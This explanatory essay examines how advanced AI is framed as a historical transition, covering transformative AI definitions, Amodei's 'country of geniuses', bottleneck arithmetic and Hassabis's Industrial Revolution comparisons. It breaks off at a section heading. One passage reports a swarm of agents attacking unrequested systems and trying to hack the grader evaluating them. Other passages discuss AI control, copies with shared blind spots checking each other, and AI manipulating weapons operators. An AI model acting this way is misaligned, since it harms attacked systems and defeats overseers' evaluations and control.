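# Advanced AI described as a turning point in history: the main framings and metaphors

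## What it means to call AI a historical transition

People who call advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a turning point in history mean that machines able to do much of the work of human minds will change human life about as deeply as farming or the factory did, and perhaps more deeply. The heads of the largest AI companies often say this, as do some philosophers, economists and philanthropists. Other scholars regard AI as a familiar kind of technology whose effects will come slowly. Much of the debate relies on comparisons. Proponents compare advanced AI to a country of geniuses, a new species or the adolescence of a civilization, while skeptics tend to compare it to electricity. AI company heads have a financial interest in the claim, because a product that opens a new era is worth more, so their statements need the same testing as anyone else's.

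### Three claims that sound alike

Talk of AI "transforming" the world can mean at least three things. The most modest is that AI is a useful product, which people pay for because it saves them work. A bigger claim is that AI is a general purpose technology, the economists' term for inventions like the steam engine and electricity, which start out crude, spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. The biggest claim is that AI begins a new era, changing life as much as the factory did.

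Evidence for one of these claims does little to establish the next. Strong sales show that a product is useful, but not that hospitals, farms and courts will all reorganize around it, and even that reorganization might fall short of a new era. Electricity changed nearly every part of daily life, yet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine alone changed measures of human well-being as sharply as the Industrial Revolution did.

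In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recalled that a few years earlier people in his position already suspected AI would be one of the rare technologies that reshape all of policy, as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics and the Industrial Revolution reshaped economic and social life. To anyone who looked only at what AI could do at the time, it seemed closer to "the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency". Amodei complained that this gave lawmakers little reason to act.

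Comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes a different claim from comparing it to the Industrial Revolution. Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy but left most of the economy as it was, while the Industrial Revolution changed how nearly everyone worked and lived. Someone could reasonably accept the first comparison and reject the second.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

AI that begins a new historical era is usually called transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), was looking for causes where money might matter most, and began by asking which developments in history had mattered most. Farming and industry came to mind first, so Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or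 more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because two such transitions had happened in roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, Karnofsky thought it would be a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented.

"Comparable to the Industrial Revolution" leaves a lot of room for judgment, as Karnofsky admitted, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways:

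- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It could itself be the main driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

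Someone could check the test about jobs and wages against labor statistics, but the tests about science and weapons depend on what people later decide caused the change. In a separate note, Open Philanthropy stressed that it meant something far larger than what most people mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found this looser usage in writing by Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House, which described AI as "transforming" finance, the world or American life and meant changes already under way. They proposed sorting such claims by the size of the change. On their account, every transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it, whatever will, knowledge and resources it had. Transformative changes differ in breadth (how many areas of life they reach) and in extremity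 (how large they are for their time), which gives three levels.

| Level | What changes irreversibly | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society; a pervasive rise in productivity is one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | As broad as the level above, and extreme enough to change the basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

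Their labels clash with Karnofsky's. Their term for what he calls transformative AI is "*radically* transformative AI", and they use plain "transformative AI" for AI whose impact is only as large as electricity's. Karnofsky's sense is the one to keep in mind.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also find no clear historical case of a single invention opening an era. Scholars don't agree that the steam engine alone caused the Industrial Revolution, which seems to have come from a cluster of technologies combined with social causes. They answer this objection by suggesting that AI may already be a cluster, since language processing, computer vision and robot learning all grow out of the same underlying methods. That seems fair, but it is an argument about how to count technologies, so it removes the objection without giving much positive support to the claim that AI will open an era.

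The other two common terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, describe what a machine can do, whereas "transformative" describes what happens to the world. AGI is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The definition Karnofsky took from Wikipedia in 2016 requires a machine that could perform "any intellectual task that a human being can". *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, requires more, defining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Superintelligence is more capable still. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as an intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest".

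The breadth of an AI's abilities doesn't necessarily determine how much it changes society. Karnofsky imagined AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while lacking many other human skills. Conversely, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that someone might doubt whether even human-level AI could match the Industrial Revolution by itself. In everyday use, people tend to ignore these distinctions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, lists AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence as alternative names for "powerful AI", Amodei's preferred term.

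### The word "transition" in company missions

Anthropic's mission includes the idea of a passage between eras. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its models, says the company exists "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". It adds that humanity can get parts of this transition wrong, provided it avoids mistakes from which it can't recover. In the company values listed in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic also commits to helping "make this transition go well".

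OpenAI describes AI as a historical transition in its explanations of its mission, not in the mission itself, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for a gradual transition over a sudden one because it would give people and institutions time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It also describes "transitioning to a world with superintelligence" as perhaps the most important project in human history. *Built for broad benefit* (2026) restates the mission with more emphasis on systems that help people do more of what they choose and leave them to judge what matters.

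### How a comparison brings conclusions with it

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson gave the standard account of how such language works in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (1980). They argue that people understand an abstract thing in terms of a more concrete one, and apply what they know about the concrete thing to the abstract one. Their example is "time is money". Because money is a limited resource, people treat time as one too, and they budget it, invest it and run out of it. Lakoff and Johnson call these inherited conclusions entailments, and nobody has to argue for them.

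A metaphor also highlights some aspects of its subject and hides others. Describing ideas as people, for example, draws attention to their births, parents and infancy, but makes it easy to forget that they also have a price. Lakoff and Johnson concluded that no single metaphor comes close to defining an abstract concept, and that people need several metaphors, often contradictory ones, to understand it.

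They went further and held that the human conceptual system is "fundamentally metaphorical in character". This is disputable. The essay *Argument is War*, on a Portland State University website, notes that Vervaeke and Kennedy challenged some of the group's arguments in 1996. The dispute matters little for AI, where it is enough to accept the theory's more modest claim that comparisons suggest conclusions. Experiments can measure how much comparisons actually influence what people conclude.

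Describing a transition "through" transformative AI implies that the transition will end, and that the remaining question is how to get through it safely, not whether to begin. All of this may be true of AI, but the word itself is no evidence for it. OpenAI and Anthropic do argue openly for parts of it. OpenAI writes that the upside of AGI is too great for stopping its development forever to be possible or desirable (though a great upside is a better reason to think stopping undesirable than to think it impossible). Anthropic, in *Core Views on AI Safety*, admits that it might prefer a transition that took centuries, says that it has to prepare for the one it expects, and grants that the whole picture "may be completely wrongheaded". Readers can dispute explicit claims like these more easily than the assumptions implied by "through".

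### Five questions for any framing

Historical comparisons work in much the same way as metaphors, and the same five questions help to bring out what either kind assumes.

1. Which past event or thing does the speaker compare AI to? The choice fixes the size of the claim before any evidence comes in. Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote, chose fire and electricity and declared AI more profound than both.

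2. What quantity changes? It might be income, the pace of research or military strength. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average world economic output and war-making capacity over some 4,000 years, and both lines turn sharply upward at the Industrial Revolution. A claim about a new era that names no quantity is very hard to prove wrong.

3. How fast does it change? Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from the middle of the 18th century to the middle of the 19th. OpenAI's 2023 essay allows for a slow start but expects the final stages to go "pretty quickly", so two people who both invoke a revolution can differ by decades.

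4. What limits the change? Cleverness may be plentiful while something else stays scarce. Amodei, who expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, points out that a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. Without reform, Amodei expects the extra candidates to jam the system.

5. What action does the comparison suggest? Amodei currently favors the comparison with cars, airplanes and drugs, and from it he derives mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models, on the pattern of the US Federal Aviation Administration. If the strongest systems come to look more like nuclear materials, he writes, governments may need harsher measures. Here most of the policy follows from the choice of comparison, so the argument has to be about whether the comparison fits.

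### What AI can do in December 2026

AI can now do some things that experts had expected to be decades away. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), some people wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence. Amodei says AI also writes most of the code at major AI companies.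 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the record at about five hours in January and about twelve after the next major Claude release, with an uncertainty range from 5 to 66 hours. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had found that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). AI has improved less at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests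 of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Williams pictures a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggles to plan a wedding, and leaves open whether the skill behind the Riemann proof extends much beyond mathematics and code.

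## A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Amodei's own image for what is coming is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 about what the world might gain from AI if everything goes right. Amodei finds "AGI" imprecise and weighed down by science fiction, so he writes about "powerful AI", by which he means a system with six properties:

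1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It has everything that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all more skillfully than the most capable humans.
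3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and gets on with them alone, asking questions when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each reading and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed (though slow software or slow experiments may hold them back).
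6. The copies can work on separate tasks or cooperate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs.

The first four describe a very able remote worker, and the "country" comes from the number of copies and their speed. A million copies working at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking in an hour as 50 million people. But if each step of a problem depends on the one before, a million copies are little better than one, and only the speed helps.

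### How much of the country exists in December 2026

In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though he said it might take much longer. With 2026 nearly over, AI has some of the six properties but not others.

The clearest success is in mathematics. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* claimed only that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. Ten months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which would surely have won a Nobel Prize if mathematics had one. Because Alpöge took part, the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

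Mathematics also suits AI better than almost any other science. It doesn't require growing cells, recruiting patients or getting regulatory approval, and a computer can check every step of a finished argument. The proof is therefore good evidence that machine geniuses are possible, but only weak evidence about how fast they would cure diseases.

Amodei reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's newest model in January, did better on one of the company's engineering interviews than any human candidate ever had. He also warns that writing all the code is different from doing a software engineer's whole job, which includes testing, managing computers and much else. AI seems further from the level of a Nobel laureate on tasks that call for judgment, such as designing tests, which METR asked models to do. Amodei argues that models are advancing fairly evenly, so unevenness in their abilities may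 not matter in the end. He may be right, but their abilities are still very uneven in late 2026.

AI partly meets Amodei's criterion for long tasks. METR's twelve-hour time horizon covers the "hours" in his definition and arguably the "days", but not the "weeks". That horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker.

Copies of a model can work together, but not always in ways people want. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents (AI programs that act on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them.

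A model's skill at proofs and code is little evidence of whether it can run a laboratory, the ability that matters most for Amodei's hopes in medicine. He based the figure of millions of copies on projections of how large computing clusters would be by about 2027. In June 2026 he still thought the full country of geniuses was a year or two away, if AI kept improving with computing power as it had for a decade.

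### Neither magic nor negligible

Suppose the country did exist. How fast would it change the world? Amodei rejects two extreme answers.

Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Someone still has to build the hardware and run the biological experiments, so he doesn't expect superior intelligence to change the world within seconds or days by improving itself and solving every scientific and practical problem almost at once.

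The other extreme is the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because real-world data or social obstacles already limit the pace of progress. Amodei credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising this worry seriously, though he doubts that either fully believes it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act in the world and not just analyze it. He expects the truth to be a "messy admixture" of the two extremes that differs from field to field.

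That answer is hard to disagree with, but it predicts little until someone says which fields are which. Amodei tries to do that with an idea from economics.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return of an input is how much one more unit of it adds to output when the other inputs stay the same. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots barely helps. He proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what period. When intelligence is plentiful, something else limits output, and he lists five candidates.

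The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to happen in sequence because each builds on the last. Projects like curing a cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

The next limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between their many clever theories, so Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. *Living Together* (2017) makes the same point about prediction in general. Newton's laws describe how a ball bounces, but you can't use them to predict where it will go next unless you know where it is now, and in most real problems nearly all the data are missing.

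Some things are also too complex or chaotic to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends forecasts only slightly. Suppose, to use an example that is not Amodei's, that errors double every day. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller would then extend the forecast by about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

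People also impose limits through laws, habits and governments that change slowly, and an AI with good values would respect many of these limits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, all of which work well technically. The last limit he lists is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimeter before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

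These limits, except for the laws of physics, may loosen over time. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or help design better clinical trials. Amodei expects bottlenecks to hold AI back heavily at first, then less and less as it finds ways around them, so the argument is about how quickly that will happen.

### How much a bottleneck costs

A short calculation, which does not come from Amodei, makes his argument easier to test. Take a project of any length and let *s* be the share of it that AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for patients to recover. AI does the rest *k* times faster. The fixed part still takes *s* of the original time, and the rest, which used to take 1 − *s*, now takes (1 − *s*)/*k*. Dividing the old time by the new gives

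speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. The table applies it to the slow and fast ends of Amodei's range of AI speeds, and to an imaginary AI that takes no time.

| Share that AI can't speed up | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
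| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If AI does the work a hundred times faster, a ten-year project that includes one year of unavoidable waiting takes about 13 months. If three of the ten years are waiting, it takes just over three years. The project can finish ten times sooner only if waiting makes up about 9% or less of the original time. Once AI is this fast, making it faster hardly helps, which is what Amodei means by decreasing returns to intelligence. In the project with three years of waiting, going from a hundredfold to an infinite speed-up would save less than a month.

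The formula leaves out two things that his forecast for biology depends on. It describes a single project, while a country of geniuses could run thousands at once. It also holds *s* fixed, whereas he expects AI to shrink it.

### The compressed 21st century

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he was convinced it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medicine.

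Biologists have often objected that AI can analyze data better but can't produce more data or improve its quality, so poor data will still give poor results. Amodei replies that they are picturing a tool for data analysis, while he means a virtual biologist. It would choose the experiments, run them using laboratory robots or by directing people as a professor directs graduate students, and invent new methods of measurement.

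He then says that a few discoveries, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR gene editing, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. These are often new ways to measure living things or intervene in them. He counts roughly one such discovery a year and believes that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He therefore predicts that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

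This argument depends on talent being what is missing, and Amodei offers several signs that it is. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than random search. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes generally. Successful projects are often low-budget afterthoughts, so money alone can't explain them. Since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could pursue them at the same time.

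These are reasonable clues, but some fit other explanations. Someone who makes one great discovery tends to get a better laboratory and better students, which help with the next. Amodei also cites promising work, such as mRNA vaccine research, that was delayed for years because other scientists wouldn't support it. In those cases somebody already had the idea but lacked backing, which looks like a constraint from humans, an item on his own list, rather than a shortage of intelligence.

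The arithmetic also has a gap. If the big discoveries drive half of all progress and come ten times faster, while the other half continues at its current pace, biology speeds up by a factor of 5.5. To reach ten, the other half must speed up too. Amodei says that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. That may be right, but it is an imprecise claim, and a large part of the forecast depends on it.

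Amodei expects a tenfold speedup. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years in one, although both mean going at least a hundred times faster. Experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them, so a few rounds would take several years, however many geniuses worked in parallel.

He expects the compressed century to include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most genetic disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He suggests that cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more, and points out that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. His cancer forecast therefore needs AI to do more than compress a century of the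 present trend.

The lifespan forecast is also based on a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling would match that trend. Amodei admits that the earlier gain came from preventing premature deaths, mostly in childhood, and that slowing aging is a different problem. He also notes that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within the decade, people might not know it by then.

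### Drug trials

A discovery doesn't help patients until it becomes a treatment, and much of the time that takes is fixed. If the regulatory process takes the seven to eight years that Amodei gives, even a perfect drug designed on the first day would take up most of the decade he allows, leaving no time for a second try.

By contrast, other mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof within weeks. A drug candidate that entered the regulatory process on the day Alpöge announced the proof would typically complete that process in late 2033 or 2034. These timelines would be the same even if AI had found both the proof and the drug candidate in an afternoon.

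Amodei anticipates this objection and argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, and it takes a very large study to tell such a small benefit from chance. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. The mRNA vaccines for COVID were approved in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. If each drug takes about a year, five to ten years allows several rounds of trial and error.

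COVID was a favorable case, however, because the virus was spreading so widely that researchers could count infections in each group within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's takes much longer, because researchers have to wait to see who develops the disease. Amodei wants regulators to decide in advance when they would accept "surrogate endpoints", early signs in the body that stand in for the eventual outcome. He also suggests that they set standards for AI predictions of toxic effects, and for comparison groups assembled from data so that a trial needs fewer volunteers. All this could bring down the fixed share. But someone first has to establish that an early sign predicts the disease, which may itself take a long study.

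Amodei also makes the good point that medicine has an unusually strong record of adopting technologies that work. Many such technologies go unused in other fields, but doctors and patients generally use drugs once they exist. So the delay comes mainly before approval, where reform could shorten it.

Amodei has not backed away from the forecast. In 2024 he described a world 7 to 12 years off, and in September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Both ranges run from 2031 to 2036. But in June 2026 he still thought the country of geniuses was a year or two away, and five to ten years after its arrival would be 2032 to 2038. To fit the September forecast, either medical progress has to be slightly faster than he first thought or some of the cures have to come before the country of geniuses.

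### Fifty million geniuses as a security problem

In January 2026 Amodei put the same image to a very different use. *The Adolescence of Technology*, whose title compares humanity to a teenager with dangerous new powers, is about risks. In it Amodei asks readers to suppose that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has, say, 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. They also think faster, taking ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. The reader is the national security adviser of a major state and has to decide what to worry about. Amodei lists five things:

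1. The country may have hostile goals of its own, and may be able to dominate the world through weapons, hacking, propaganda or manufacturing.
2. It may do whatever anyone asks, like a country of mercenaries, so that terrorists can use some of its people to cause far more destruction.
3. A dictator or a rogue company may control it and use it to seize power over everyone else.
4. It may take part peacefully in the world economy and still cause mass unemployment or extreme concentrations of wealth, simply by being so productive.
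5. It may change the world so quickly that the side effects are destabilizing.

He thinks a competent official would report "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". He finds it absurd that many American policymakers seem unconcerned.

Some press coverage stated the claim more firmly than Amodei had. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to him a strong belief that the world would face the country of geniuses within a year or two, but he had written of "a decent chance" of that and a very strong chance within the next few years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, reported the essay for Fortune under a headline in which every AI cluster "will have" the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei had offered the 50 million as a number to imagine.

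In Amodei's 2024 essay, "country" means little more than a large number of workers, and most of the argument is about what would slow them down. In his 2026 essay, the country has intentions, an army and perhaps a dictator, and the bottlenecks get much less attention. Yet they should slow conquest as well as medical research, since a fleet of drones needs factories, materials and testing, just as a new drug needs patients for its trials. Amodei does say in a footnote that many of powerful AI's effects on society may take a few years longer to appear than the AI itself, and he calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to building it.

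If the bottlenecks do apply, the threats that depend least on the physical world should come first. Hacking and propaganda happen almost entirely on computers, so AI can speed up most of the work. Events so far fit this. In June 2026, Amodei's main evidence that AI had become dangerous was the discovery that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, posed real risks to cybersecurity. He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon.

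Amodei answers two objections to the security argument. The first is that the geniuses have no bodies. He replies that they could take over existing robots, design new ones or pay people to act for them. The second is that nuclear weapons would deter them. He replies that powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines, manipulate the people who run the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that these may be impossible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on it.

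### Is genius the ceiling?

Taken literally, the phrase implies that AI will be no smarter than the smartest humans. Readers who expected much more objected that Amodei had given no reason for progress to stop near that level, when machines might become vastly smarter and more numerous within the same ten years.

Amodei anticipated that some readers would find his picture "pretty tame". In a footnote, he wrote that they should "touch grass", and that society could probably not absorb change much faster than this without extreme turbulence. That is a reason to want a limit on the pace of change, but it doesn't show that there will be one. He answered the objection more directly in another footnote, where he wrote that powerful AI would probably help to build even more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine because other factors would eventually limit what the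 extra intelligence could do.

Others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. Getting more of either would require advancing the whole economy, which nearly everyone is already working on. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy, considers what happens if each gain in intelligence makes the next one only slightly easier. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then over a long time *T* it grows roughly like *T* log *T*. Between 100 and 1,000 units of time, it would increase 15-fold, compared with 10-fold under linear growth. This would not be an explosion, though according to the post nobody knows whether designing machines works this way.

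Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that diminishing returns to computing don't make AI weak, because AI can also draw on more resources and because a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate advantage in results. The point about small advantages seems right for contests, where being slightly better than everyone else may be enough to win. It seems less relevant to curing a disease, which doesn't depend on being ahead of anyone.

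By September 2026 Amodei was more worried about AI that builds AI than he had been in his footnote, and said it was the main reason progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's November pledge that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to make future models more capable. Reece also quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who want evolving limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. Such limits would be needed only if AI were not going to stop at the level of a genius by itself.

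Amodei's claim about medicine, that more intelligence would run into other limits, could still be true. Cell cultures and clinical trials could limit progress even if AI keeps getting smarter. But "genius" then describes how much the country can get done, and is a poor guide to how intelligent its inhabitants might be.

### Copies and citizens

Copies of a single model vary much less than fifty million people do. People disagree with one another and have different teachers, blind spots and loyalties. This variety is a large part of what makes a country hard to corrupt and good at catching its own mistakes.

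The difference matters most when copies check each other's work. Suppose a reviewer misses a given flaw 10% of the time. If three reviewers err independently, all three miss it in one case in a thousand. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all three miss it in one case in ten, and adding a million more copies doesn't lower that rate.

Amodei makes this point himself when he discusses whether good AI systems could keep bad ones in check, as people do with one another. He doubts it because companies train their systems in similar ways, so those methods may fail in all of them at once, and because nearly all systems may derive from a very small number of base models. The swarm in the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei likens to a "fanatically devoted collective", had almost nothing in common with a population of independent people. So his definition compares the copies to human colleagues,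 while his warnings depend on the copies being much more alike than colleagues are. The comparison to colleagues may be close enough for research, at least where experiments or proof checkers catch the errors, but the copies' similarity matters more for safety.

### Whose country?

Calling the software inside a datacenter a country makes it natural to think about AI in terms of espionage, deterrence and arms races. A country has its own territory, borders and interests, and other countries are its neighbors, allies or rivals. None of this is obviously true of a datacenter, which has an owner, buys electricity and is subject to government inspection.

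Amodei accepts part of this. In January's essay he writes that the analogy "is not perfect", because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to strange and alien in their motives. His third worry also takes the owner into account. The owner he fears most is the Chinese Communist Party, so he wants to sell China no advanced chips, chip-making tools or datacenters. He argues that the owner's opponents, without a comparable country of geniuses, would be outsmarted at every turn, as in "a war between humans and mice".

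Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination, and why Amodei treats models as decisive while giving little attention to factories, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

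Amodei's best answer to the question about small leads is that they may grow. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, whoever is ahead may pull further ahead and become very hard to catch. A slight lead in models would then matter more than a slight lead in steel, but only if self-improvement has the large effect that his 2024 footnote played down. His answer also leaves Bauschard's last question open, since even a very large lead doesn't help whoever holds it if nobody can control the AI.

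Amodei's position has moved somewhat. In January he couldn't see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop building powerful AI. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, he proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on the pace of AI development, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

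## Ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed

Amodei's compressed century covers biology and medicine, while Demis Hassabis makes a similar claim about society as a whole. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He says that artificial general intelligence will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. Unlike most talk of a new era, his forecast contains numbers, but it is still hard to test because impact has no agreed unit and the size of the forecast depends heavily on which one is used.

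### How the comparison grew

Hassabis first made the claim in July 2024 without giving a multiple or a speed. He told a London conference that human-level AI would be "at least as big as the Industrial Revolution, possibly bigger", and more like the arrival of electricity or even fire (Landi, 2024, *AI ‘has potential to be one of biggest inventions’*). About a year later he told The Guardian that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", hedging only the speed (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*).

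In December 2025, Demis Hassabis said in Google DeepMind's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* that the change would "probably" be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and "probably" ten times faster, taking a decade instead of a century. In April 2026 he told another podcast that he "sometimes" quantified AGI this way, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. A month later, in a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published, he multiplied the two tens to get "a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution" and called that "probably an underestimate". He was more cautious in his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, where he wrote that the impact would be "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". In December 2026, in a conversation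 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he gave ten times the impact as a minimum, according to the Chinese transcript in 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026).

The hedges have varied, but the number has stayed at ten since August 2025, even though AI has changed enormously in that time. An estimate based on measurements would probably have changed too. Neither the essay nor the Stanford talk contains a calculation, and at Stanford Hassabis came close to saying that none exists when he remarked that a hundredfold is probably enough for people to try to comprehend. He seems to use the number to tell people that the change will be very large and very fast.

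Hassabis has the same commercial interest as other AI leaders. He stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), but he still chairs the laboratory and is chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He told the Stanford audience that some of his peers sounded far too certain, and that the public might be picking up on ulterior motives such as raising money. In April he also called AI "a bit overhyped" for the coming year but underappreciated over ten, which suggests that selling this year's product is not his only aim.

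### What the Industrial Revolution did

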